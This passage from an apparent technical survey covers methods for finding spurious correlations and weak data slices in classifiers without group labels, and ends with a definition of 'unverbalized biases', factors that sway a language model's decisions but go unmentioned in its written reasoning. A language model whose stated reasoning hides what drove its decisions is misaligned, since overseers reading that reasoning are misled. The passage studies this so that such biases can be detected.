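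*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti et al., 2020) restricts the reweighting by having a second network, the adversary, compute each example's weight from its class label and its features, excluding protected ones such as race and sex. The adversary trains to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier trains to lower it. In principle, similar examples with the same label get similar weights, so it is harder for the adversary to single out one odd example.

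Creager and colleagues compared adversarial reweighting with EIIL on US census data. They altered the data so that a person's combination of race and sex predicted income in the training set, and reversed the pattern in the test set. Standard training was right 31.1% of the time, adversarial reweighting 61.3% and EIIL 78.8%. The test favours EIIL because EIIL is designed for correlations that change, while adversarial reweighting is designed for groups with too few examples. The researchers consider the two methods complementary.

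### Noisy labels and hard examples

All methods that look for high loss have trouble telling a neglected group from bad data. Suppose that 10,000 training images include 100 exceptions to the spurious correlation and 300 mislabeled images. A first model that has learned only the shortcut will misclassify nearly all 400. If Just Train Twice then uses λ = 50, the second model trains on about 5,000 copies of exceptions and 15,000 copies of mislabeled images.

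Early in training, mislabelled examples look much like exceptions to the spurious correlation. Networks fit exceptions late, and Nam and colleagues connect their loss curves to earlier findings that networks also fit randomly labelled examples late. The loss they use for their biased network was already a known remedy for noisy labels. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) points out that an exception amounts to a mislabelled example for a network that predicts the spurious attribute.

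Hard examples cause a milder version of the same problem. On MultiNLI, a model trained the standard way misclassifies 18% of test examples, for many reasons besides negation words. The worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set in Just Train Twice, compared with 1.0% of the training data. The published figures imply that the error set contained roughly 30% of the training examples. This may explain why the method gained less than five points on MultiNLI.

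Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to the Rawlsian methods. In classification, the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases, so helping it can make a model sensitive to outliers without helping any disadvantaged community.

Liu and colleagues measured how closely the examples that CVaR upweights match the intended group. During training on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the highest-loss examples varied between 1% and 10%. At some points CVaR gave extra weight to only 20% of these birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, about three points above standard training.

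Part of CVaR's problem is that it reselects its examples at every step. When Just Train Twice was changed to recompute its error set every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when the set was recomputed every 50 passes. Liu and colleagues did not have a full explanation for why a fixed set works better.

### Group labels return through the validation set

None of the results above is entirely free of group labels. Every method has settings, such as T and λ, and Liu and colleagues chose them by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They then repeated the tuning with average accuracy, which needs no group labels. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply:

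| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Tuning on average accuracy usually selected longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights. Both help the model memorize individual exceptions, which removes the errors the method depends on.

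Just Train Twice needs few labels. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 were enough. The main obstacle is that somebody must already suspect the background before labelling even 119 images by it, and then the bias is no longer hidden. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that this defeats the purpose, and that anyone with a labelled set could use it to retrain the network's last layer directly.

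### Tuning without group labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues replaced the validation labels with a biased model's predictions. They take a pretrained network, freeze it, and fit a linear classifier for the class on its activations. Such a simple classifier tends to rely on the shortcut. They then sort the validation examples by true class and by the biased classifier's prediction, which makes four cells in a two-class task. A landbird that the biased classifier calls a waterbird is probably on water. The lowest accuracy in any cell substitutes for worst-group accuracy:

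$$\min_{y,\,\hat{b}}\ \frac{\text{correct predictions among examples with class } y \text{ and biased prediction } \hat{b}}{\text{examples with class } y \text{ and biased prediction } \hat{b}}$$

The method, called uLA, uses the same predictions in training. For each example, it adds to each class score the logarithm of how often that class occurs with the biased classifier's prediction. The added term already accounts for the shortcut, so the main network has to learn what the shortcut leaves out. uLA drops the term at test time. Compared with the tuned results of Just Train Twice, its worst-group accuracy was close on Waterbirds (86.1%) and higher on CelebA (86.5%).

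The score's reliability depends on how the biased classifier is built. On a set of corrupted photographs, the group-balanced version of the score had a correlation of 0.82 with true test performance when the underlying network was trained without class labels, and 0.69 when it was fully supervised. A supervised network can fit the whole training set, leaving too few mistakes to be useful.

Pezeshki and colleagues addressed the same difficulty by judging each example with a model that has not trained on it. Their method, XRM, trains twin networks on random halves of the data. When one twin misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM may change that example's label to the mistaken prediction. With two classes, the chance of a change is 2p − 1, where p is the twin's confidence, so it rises from zero at 0.5 confidence to 90% at 0.95. Training on the changed labels reinforces the twins'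 errors until they rely almost entirely on the shortcut. XRM then puts an example in the "mistake" environment if either twin's prediction differs from the original label.

XRM chooses its settings by counting changed labels, so it needs no group labels at any stage. Pezeshki and colleagues averaged worst-group accuracy over the same four datasets that Liu and colleagues used. Group DRO scored 80.4% with XRM's environments and 80.5% with human group labels. Without group labels for validation, standard training scored 63.9% and Just Train Twice scored 58.9%.

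XRM still fails on a reversed version of Colored MNIST, where colour is the valid cue. It scored 57%, compared with 85% for standard training.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, a method that relies less on errors. CoBalT divides each image into a few regions and clusters similar regions across the dataset into "concepts", such as water or bamboo. It then samples training images so that the classes are more balanced within each concept. For example, waterbirds that share the bamboo concept with many landbirds appear more often. Each combination of class and concept also serves as a group for validation. CoBalT reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA.

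Concepts have an advantage when a dataset has several spurious cues, because there can be many concepts, whereas a split into errors and non-errors produces only two sets. UrbanCars, for example, pairs city cars with city backgrounds and objects such as fireplugs, and country cars with rural backgrounds and animals. CoBalT reached 80.0% worst-group accuracy on this dataset, while EIIL, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice all scored below 60%. Arefin and colleagues expect less benefit where concepts do not occupy separate regions of an image, as with gender in a photograph of a face.

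Mistakes also cannot reveal a group that is missing from the data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise the shapes of coloured objects in photographs of a robot arm, with each shape shown in only some of the colours. With half of the combinations missing, Just Train Twice averaged 48.9% across all combinations and group DRO 46.0%, close to the 47.7% from standard training, because there were no examples of the missing groups to give more weight to. uLA reached 80.5%, but the researchers credit its pretrained network rather than its biased classifier, which did not recover the colours well.

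### How close label-free training has come by 2026

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method called D2CP. The method trains an image generator to rebuild each picture from a small set of numerical codes, which encourages each code to capture one attribute. It then trains a linear classifier to predict the class from the codes. It treats the codes that most influence the classifier's confident predictions as spurious, and uses them to give each image a substitute attribute label.

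The second stage adapts a large pretrained vision network in two branches, one for the class and one for the inferred attribute. D2CP takes the directions that each branch's classifier uses and removes them from the other branch's activations. It trains both branches with group DRO, and also uses a second set of groups from XRM.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift contains photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. This version of Colored MNIST has a 99% correlation between colour and class.

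| Dataset | No debiasing | Best earlier method listed as label-free | D2CP | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.0% | 89.9% | 90.8% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 67.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| MetaShift | 71.7% | 77.5% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.4% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.3% |

D2CP outperforms several methods that use group labels, but the best such method on each dataset still outperforms it by 0.2 to 2.7 points, a far smaller gap than in 2021.

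The results in the table are only roughly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues took most of the other results from the original papers, which used different networks. For example, D2CP uses a vision transformer, while uLA used the older ResNet-50. Some of the leads are also small given how few test examples the groups contain. On CelebA, where the smallest test group has 180 photographs, D2CP is 0.7 points ahead of the best earlier label-free result.

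It is also unclear whether D2CP avoids the validation problem. Zhao and colleagues selected the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and they do not say that they inferred those groups. Their list of label-free methods includes Just Train Twice at 86.7% on Waterbirds, a score that Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning with group labels. In this comparison, "label-free" seems to mean only that the training examples have no group labels. uLA, XRM and CoBalT are therefore better evidence of what is possible without any group labels.

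Newer techniques still rely on a model's mistakes. Without the groups from XRM, D2CP's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.3% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 71.8% on MetaShift. The inferred attribute labels were least accurate for the examples where accuracy mattered most. On CelebA, they matched the true gender label for 98.7% of blond women in the training set but only 50.3% of blond men.

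### Groups without names

These methods can produce a fairer classifier without identifying what was wrong with the original. Just Train Twice produces a list of misclassified images, and EIIL and XRM produce two sets of examples. To identify the bias, a person has to look through the images and guess what those in each group have in common. Researchers didn't have to do this on Waterbirds because they already knew what the bias was.

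Pezeshki and colleagues also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no group labels. The planes that XRM classified correctly were mostly in blue skies and the deer mostly on green land, while the misclassified ones were less typical. The researchers concluded that background colour was a spurious cue. This contrast was easy to see, but a difference in scanner settings between two sets of X-rays might be hard to see.

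Concepts and codes also come without names, but they make the guess easier. Arefin and colleagues named CoBalT's concepts by looking at the image regions in each cluster. Zhao and colleagues replaced the suspect code of one CelebA photograph with the code from another and generated a new image. The face changed gender while pose and most other details stayed the same, which is fairly direct evidence that the code represents gender.

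## Grouping errors into slices and describing them in words

A bird classifier's mistakes might include waterbirds in forests, blurred photographs and images with the wrong label. Someone looking through all of them at once could easily miss the pattern of waterbirds in forests. *Slice discovery* methods group mistakes that have something recognisable in common, and some also propose a description of each group.

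A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share an attribute. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. A slice discovery method receives a finished model and an audit set with class labels, and returns rules that assign examples to slices. If S = 1 for examples inside a slice and S = 0 for the rest, the model underperforms on the slice when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=1] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=0] + \epsilon$$

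where ℓ is the loss and ε is a margin that depends on the application. In their own experiments they used accuracy instead of loss, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

The inequality alone is easy to satisfy, because the set of all misclassified examples satisfies it. A useful slice must also be *coherent*, meaning its members share a concept that an expert in the field would recognise, such as "X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain". Coherence has no agreed formula, and slice discovery methods differ mostly in how they try to achieve it.

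### How Domino works

Domino first converts each image into an *embedding*, a vector computed by a network other than the audited model. For everyday photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP places images and text in the same space and puts an image close to phrases that describe it. Domino needs only predictions from the audited model, so it also works on models whose internals are inaccessible.

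The second step fits a *mixture model*, which treats the audit set as a blend of 25 slices. Each slice has a typical location and spread in the embedding space, a distribution of true classes and a distribution of predictions. Domino adjusts all of these together to maximise

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where P(S_j) is the share of the data in slice j, and z, y and ŷ are an example's embedding, true class and predicted class. A simpler option would be to add each example's loss to its embedding as one more number and then cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often failed, probably because one number has little influence among so many others.

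The exponent γ sets how much the classes and predictions count compared with the image's appearance. Suppose a misclassified bird image fits two equally large slices equally well by appearance and true class, but its wrong prediction has a probability of 0.8 in one slice and 0.4 in the other. With γ = 1, the image is twice as likely to belong to the first slice. With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, it is 1,024 times as likely. A high γ therefore produces slices with many errors, though the images in them may have little in common visually. Lowering γ makes the images in each slice look more alike, but the model may perform well on them, and at γ = 0 the method is ordinary clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when slices look incoherent and raising it when they contain too few errors, so the user has to judge the slices by eye.

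Domino then ranks the slices by the gap between their true and predicted classes. If a slice contains only waterbirds and the model classifies 70% of them as landbirds, the gap is |0.3 − 1| + |0.7 − 0| = 1.4. Equal numbers of opposite errors in a slice would cancel out and give a gap of zero. Domino makes this less likely by starting each slice from images that share both true and predicted classes.

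In the third step, Domino finds a phrase to describe each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the result. For waterbirds on land, the subtraction should remove most of what is typical of waterbirds and leave something closer to "forest". The candidate phrases come from a prepared list, which for one set of photographs consisted of "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

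### When a simple table of errors does better

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a known weak slice. They created the weaknesses by making a subclass rare, adding wrong labels to it, or correlating the class with another attribute. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs with a correlated attribute, the phrase it ranked first was the name of the slice or a synonym 41% of the time.

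Many of these comparisons use *precision-at-10*, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the true slice. On rare and mislabelled subclasses in photographs, Domino's mixture model averaged 0.639, about twice the score of GEORGE, which clusters a model's activations.

On correlated attributes, however, Domino did worse than a much simpler method, which sorts the audit set by true class and predicted class without using the images themselves. This makes sense when the spurious correlation is strong, because most waterbirds misclassified as landbirds will be pictured on land. uLA does something similar with a biased classifier's predictions. For hidden bias like that in Waterbirds, Domino's main contribution is therefore the phrase it generates to describe each slice.

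CLIP's language training also helped less than the headline result suggests. With simulated predictions, CLIP embeddings beat those from BiT, a network trained only on images, by 9 percentage points. With real trained models, the two performed equally well on photographs. Both beat the audited model's own activations by nearly 15 points, but by much less for correlated attributes, which a biased model's activations are likely to encode.

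### Other ways to form and name slices

Domino became a standard baseline for later methods, including ConceptScope, which uses sparse autoencoders. FACTS (2023), short for "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice", adds a step before the clustering. According to *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), FACTS strengthens the model's dependence on the features it already relies on, then looks for weak slices in CLIP's embedding space. The reasoning is similar to that of Learning from Failure, in that exceptions to a shortcut are easier to detect when the model depends on the shortcut more.

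*Bias-to-Text* (2024) captions misclassified images and extracts keywords from the captions, so it can find a spurious attribute only if a caption mentions it. *Say My Name* (2025) also describes biases in words but focuses on those the model has learned, since a correlation in the data may not affect the model's predictions.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with several of these on precision-at-10. In NICO++, they varied how strongly objects correlated with their surroundings.

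| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% correlation | NICO++, 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Waterbirds no longer separates the best methods. The amplification step in FACTS seems to matter on NICO++, which has many more combinations of object and setting. But a good score on ten images doesn't guarantee a useful slice. Domino and FACTS both scored 0.90 on CelebA, but when Zhang and colleagues used the slices to retrain a classifier's last layer, worst-group accuracy was 82.7% with Domino's slices and 60.0% with those from FACTS. Retraining uses far more than ten images per slice, which may explain the difference.

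Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, replaced clustering with a direct measure of coherence. They link each image to its k nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, and set q_ij to 1 if image j is one of image i's neighbours and 0 otherwise. The *manifold compactness* of a slice S is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S} q_{ij}$$

which is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. The measure allows for groups that form a long or curved shape in the embedding space, where distances from one end to the other are large. Variance, a more familiar measure of spread, handles these badly. In CelebA, blond men had a higher variance than blond people as a whole, even though they are the more specific group. Their compactness was higher too, as it should be for a more coherent group.

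The method, MCSD, gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,q_{ij} \qquad \text{where } \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

The first term favours images with a high loss, and the second favours images that are neighbours. α limits the slice to a chosen share of the n images, and a higher λ gives more weight to coherence relative to errors. On 886 test cases from Domino's benchmark, MCSD's precision-at-10 for correlated attributes was 47.4%, compared with 36.2% for Domino. This is better evidence than MCSD's higher compactness scores, because compactness is part of its objective.

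Among the blond photographs in CelebA, MCSD found a slice on which the model was 33.8% accurate, compared with 76.4% for the whole class. The sample images Yu and colleagues show from this slice are all of men, while just over half of those from Domino's slice are. MCSD doesn't describe its slices in words, so someone still has to notice that the images are of men.

The method also works on text. In the CivilComments dataset, the audited model recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in MCSD's slice. Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole toxic class and asked for the main difference. After checking its answer against the slice, they concluded that most comments in the slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups. The audited model apparently treated that attitude as a sign that a comment was harmless.

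### Tagging first and searching afterwards

Clusters in an embedding space can be hard to describe, and automatic descriptions are sometimes nonsense. Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example. Their method, HiBug2, instead describes the images first and then looks for errors.

HiBug2 uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image that might affect the task. Some proposals come from showing the GPT model pairs of images and asking how they differ. The GPT model then gives every image one tag for each attribute, such as "background clutter: high". HiBug2 searches for combinations of tags on which the model being tested has low accuracy, so every slice it finds already has a description.

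The large number of possible tag combinations makes the search difficult. HiBug2 starts with single tags and adds one at a time, dropping any combination that matches fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images, so the search doesn't miss any combination that matches ten or more. It ran about 510 times faster than checking every combination of four attributes.

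In a test on five classes of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 weak slices for a ResNet-18 classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another vision-language model. One of the ResNet-18 slices contained white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the classifier tended to confuse with polar bears. The worst 10% of slices overlapped by 31% among the three models, compared with 86% among four object detectors. Chen and colleagues infer that failures in classification depend more on the training data, while the detectors struggle with the same inherently difficult scenes.

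A list of 1,086 slices is hard to act on, and some of them are probably due to chance. HiBug2 reports a slice if its accuracy is more than 20 points below the overall figure. In a related test, ResNet-18's overall accuracy was 78%. If a classifier were that accurate on every kind of image, a slice of ten images would still fall below the threshold about 5% of the time, and HiBug2 checks a very large number of slices. The slices were still useful for guiding data collection. Adding about 500 training images chosen from the worst slices raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for the same number of random images.

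### How often people describe a slice correctly

Most evaluations of slice discovery check whether a method recovers a slice that the researchers already know about. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use the slices to learn something true about a model with no planted weaknesses.

They trained an image network to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, a method that clusters the model's activations together with its confidence. They also made four sets of randomly chosen errors per object as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices.

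The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images, with red borders around those where the model had missed the object. They wrote one hypothesis describing the kind of image on which the model did badly, selected the images that matched it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

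To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find other photographs of the same object that might fit the description, and picked up to 40 that did. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the object. They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) to test 136 of the hypotheses.

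Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. The figures depend on how the researchers chose the photographs, because CLIP tends to retrieve clear views that are easy for the model. For example, the model found broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The researchers therefore repeated the check in two other ways, one stricter and one more lenient.

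| Source of the images | Average number fitting the description, out of 20 | Correct, main check | Correct, stricter check | Correct, lenient check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant in all three checks. PlaneSpot's was not, although participants found slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors.

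Descriptions that fitted most of a slice's images were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Of the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. People also often described the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices from the two methods, and all three descriptions differed for 30% of the slices.

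This was a small study of students looking at everyday objects, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. The participants also wrote their descriptions without seeing the phrases that Domino can generate. But an automatic description can fit a slice and still be wrong about the model, for the same reason that a person's can.

### Checking the whole of a named group

A description can fit every image in a slice even when the model does no worse than usual on the whole group described, because slice discovery selects examples partly because the model got them wrong. Suppose an audit set has 200 photographs of people feeding giraffes, and the model finds the giraffe in 170 of them. A slice could consist of 20 of the 30 failures. "People feeding giraffes" would describe every image in the slice, but the model's accuracy on all 200 photographs would be 85%, about the same as on giraffes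 in general. Johnson and colleagues think slice discovery methods are prone to this problem because they look for concentrations of mistakes.

The remedy is to find all the examples that fit the description, including those the model got right. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) automated this for text and called it *semantic data slicing*. Their tool, SemSlicer, turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a question, "Is the text related to Muslim?" A language model answers the question for every text in the dataset, and the texts with a "yes" form the slice. The user can then measure the audited model's accuracy on that slice.

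A keyword search is cheaper but misses too much. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the comments about location. A longer list of words, written after reading 30% of those comments, still found just 65%. SemSlicer could process 6,000 online comments in 13.5 minutes for an estimated $1.70, while human annotators would cost an estimated $432.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known slices from four datasets. In the best fully automatic setup, its slices averaged an F1 score of 71.6%. F1 combines the share of selected texts that belong in the slice with the share of the true slice that the tool found. The audited models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

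Accuracy was much lower for some groups, with an F1 score of 29.8% for online comments about men. But some of the apparent errors may have been gaps in the human labels. The researchers inspected 40 comments counted as wrongly included by the tool and judged that 24 did belong. One of these mentioned "Pride" but lacked the label for homosexuality.

The result also depends on the wording of the phrase. A researcher using SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about imbalances of power, and a second run with that phrase gave more useful slices. SemSlicer cannot suggest a phrase to start with, so it complements slice discovery but doesn't replace it.

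GH-ESD combines the two steps for images. A language model describes kinds of objects the audited model may get wrong, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object in the audit set fits the description, including objects the audited model got right. GH-ESD keeps the description only if the audited model errs more often on objects that fit it better.

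Zhang and colleagues compared GH-ESD with HiBug2 on more than 12,000 images in which experts defined and labelled the weak slices. For object detection, GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% related to a true slice, and together they covered 90% of the true slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% related to a true slice, with 71% coverage. A language model judged these matches, and the benchmark was built for the kind of failure GH-ESD targets, so the margin may be smaller on other benchmarks. Still, a list of separate tags cannot easily express a relation such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

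### Medical images and records

General-purpose vision-language models are poorly suited to X-rays, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Domino then took its descriptions from those reports. It also used medical reports to describe the errors of a seizure detector that did worse on recordings of brain activity from young patients. In all three cases they show, the matching reports mentioned the patient's young age. This approach works best for factors that doctors write down.

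MCSD found slices in CheXpert, the large X-ray collection, for a model that classified patients as ill or healthy. The model was 91.0% accurate on healthy patients overall but 63.3% accurate on one slice of them. All the images that Yu and colleagues show from this slice are side views taken from the patient's left. This suggests that the angle of the X-ray affects the model's decision, but the giraffe problem applies here too. The next check would be to measure the model's accuracy on all side views of healthy patients.

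Olesen and colleagues ran a check of that kind in *Slicing Through Bias*. They used slice discovery to identify chest drains as a likely cause of the gap between men and women, and balancing the data for drains supported that explanation.

An audit can also begin with the dataset, before anyone trains a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a tool for this called G-AUDIT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026). Its full name, "Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing", suggests that it measures how useful an attribute is for predicting the label and how easily a model could detect that attribute in the input. A model could use an attribute that scores highly on both as a shortcut.

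The Jerusalem Post describes a case involving skin images from two clinics, one of them specialising in cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's images often included a ruler for tracking tumour growth. A model trained on both sets could learn to associate the ruler and the cancer clinic's camera with cancer. In a set of medical images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the attributes most likely to cause bias. In health records used to study stigmatising language, clinical specialty posed a greater risk of bias than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

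A dataset normally records each of these attributes, or software can read it from an image file. G-AUDIT therefore seems to rank only attributes that someone has listed in advance. That is still useful, since few people would think to suspect the height of an image. But someone would have to record which photographs contain a ruler before the tool could rate rulers as a risk. A high rating also applies only to the data and doesn't show whether a particular model has learned the shortcut.

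## Proposing a bias and testing it by changing the input

One way to test whether a classifier treats rulers as a sign of skin cancer is to add a ruler to a photograph that lacks one and see whether its prediction changes. Two versions of an input that differ only in the attribute being tested are called a *counterfactual pair*. Since everything else stays the same, a change in the prediction can't be due to something that usually accompanies rulers, such as the type of camera used at a cancer clinic.

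Someone has to suspect a particular bias before it can be tested. Several recent systems use a language model to list factors that might affect the task. They then make or collect inputs with and without each factor, run the audited model on them, and use a threshold or a statistical test to decide which factors matter.

### Auditing an image classifier from a description of its task

Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier-to-Bias*, had in mind a person who downloads a finished classifier and has no labelled images to test it on. Their method, C2B, needs only the classifier and a description of its task and classes. It has four steps:

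1. A language model (Llama 3.1 8B) proposes attributes for each class and the values each can take. For the class "birdhouse", one attribute is shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical.
2. The language model writes a caption for each value, such as "A photo of a spherical birdhouse".
3. C2B collects 20 images per caption, either by using CLIP to search a collection of 12 million web images or by using the search engine Bing.
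4. It runs the classifier on the images, treating each caption as the true description of its images.

The bias score of a value is the classifier's accuracy on images with that value, minus its average accuracy on the attribute's other values:

$$\phi_j = A(b_j) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} A(b_k)$$

where A(b_j) is the accuracy for value j and n is the number of values. In an invented example, a classifier recognises 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 70% of cylindrical ones and 50% of spherical ones. The score for "rectangular" is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the score for "spherical" is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

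C2B doesn't edit images, so it compares different birdhouses rather than two versions of the same one. If the spherical ones are also more often plastic, the score will mix the effects of shape and material. The samples are also small. With 20 images per caption, a single image changes an accuracy by 0.05, which is the score at which Guimard and colleagues count a bias as present.

They tested C2B on a face model with CelebA's annotations, and on standard object classifiers with ImageNet-X, a set of photographs labelled with 16 factors such as orientation. They compared it with Bias-to-Text, which needs class labels to identify the model's mistakes. The table gives the share of the annotated biases that each method found, split by whether it got the direction of the bias right. The ImageNet-X figures are for a ResNet-50 classifier.

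| Dataset | Method | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| CelebA | C2B with Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| CelebA | C2B with web collection | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| ImageNet-X | Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-X | C2B with Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet-X | C2B with web collection | 11.2% | 11.3% |

C2B found more of the annotated biases than Bias-to-Text did, but on ImageNet-X it got the direction of the bias right only half the time, no better than guessing. The low totals are less worrying, because a proposed bias counted only if its wording closely matched an annotation, and a real bias might not have been annotated.

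Much of the trouble with Classifier-to-Bias (C2B) comes from the images it retrieves. According to the paper's supplement, fewer than half of them showed both the intended class and the intended attribute value, as judged by another vision-language model. When the researchers used only images with the correct class label, C2B's scores agreed better with that model's scores, but this required the labels C2B was meant to avoid.

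Some proposals were also not biases. The language model proposed age for a classifier that decides whether a face is young, and the presence or absence of a lighthouse for the class "lighthouse". Other proposals seem worth investigating, such as lower accuracy on minibuses at night.

### Editing images

An image generator can make more closely matched pairs by editing a photograph. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests proposed biases this way and then audits the edits for unintended changes. On CelebA, five hypotheses passed the statistical test, but only two of them also passed the audit. One was that beards appear more often in photographs from the group where the model did badly, and the other was that sports stadiums do.

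A third hypothesis, that those photographs more often feature a man, passed the test with a corrected p-value of 0.003. It failed the audit because 11 of the 33 edits checked had changed the person's hair colour or turned them into someone else. Changing the hair colour can change the correct answer when the task is to recognise blond hair. But the audit removed the most direct description of CelebA's known gender bias and left the hypothesis about beards, which are only a partial proxy for gender.

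*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adds a loop in which an agent writes several hypotheses about a classifier, runs experiments, reads the classifier's scores and revises the hypotheses. It is instructed to report a bias once several experiments have made it confident. The loop lets the agent follow up a surprising result, but because it keeps experimenting until it is confident, it will sometimes mistake noise for a bias.

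### Biases that a language model's reasoning leaves out

Text is easier to edit than photographs. A language model also usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning may omit a factor that affected the decision, so a reader checking it for biases could miss some. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for these omitted factors, called *unverbalized biases*.

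Their definition covers yes-or-no decisions. For an input x and a concept c, let x⁺ be a version that promotes the concept and x⁻ a version that reduces or removes it. The model's decision M(x) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Only pairs with different decisions, called *discordant pairs*, can show a preference:

$$D^+ = \{x : M(x^+)=1,\ M(x^-)=0\} \qquad D^- = \{x : M(x^+)=0,\ M(x^-)=1\}$$

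The concept is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. First, D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain. Second, the model rarely cites the concept as a reason when its decision flips:

$$\frac{1}{|D^+ \cup D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^+ \cup D^-} V(c, x) \;\le\; \tau$$

where V is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the concept and 0 otherwise. Arcuschin and colleagues set τ to 0.3, so a model can cite a concept in up to 30% of these cases and the bias still counts as unverbalized. The size of the effect is the difference in acceptance rates, (|D⁺| − |D⁻|)/n for n pairs.

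### How the search works

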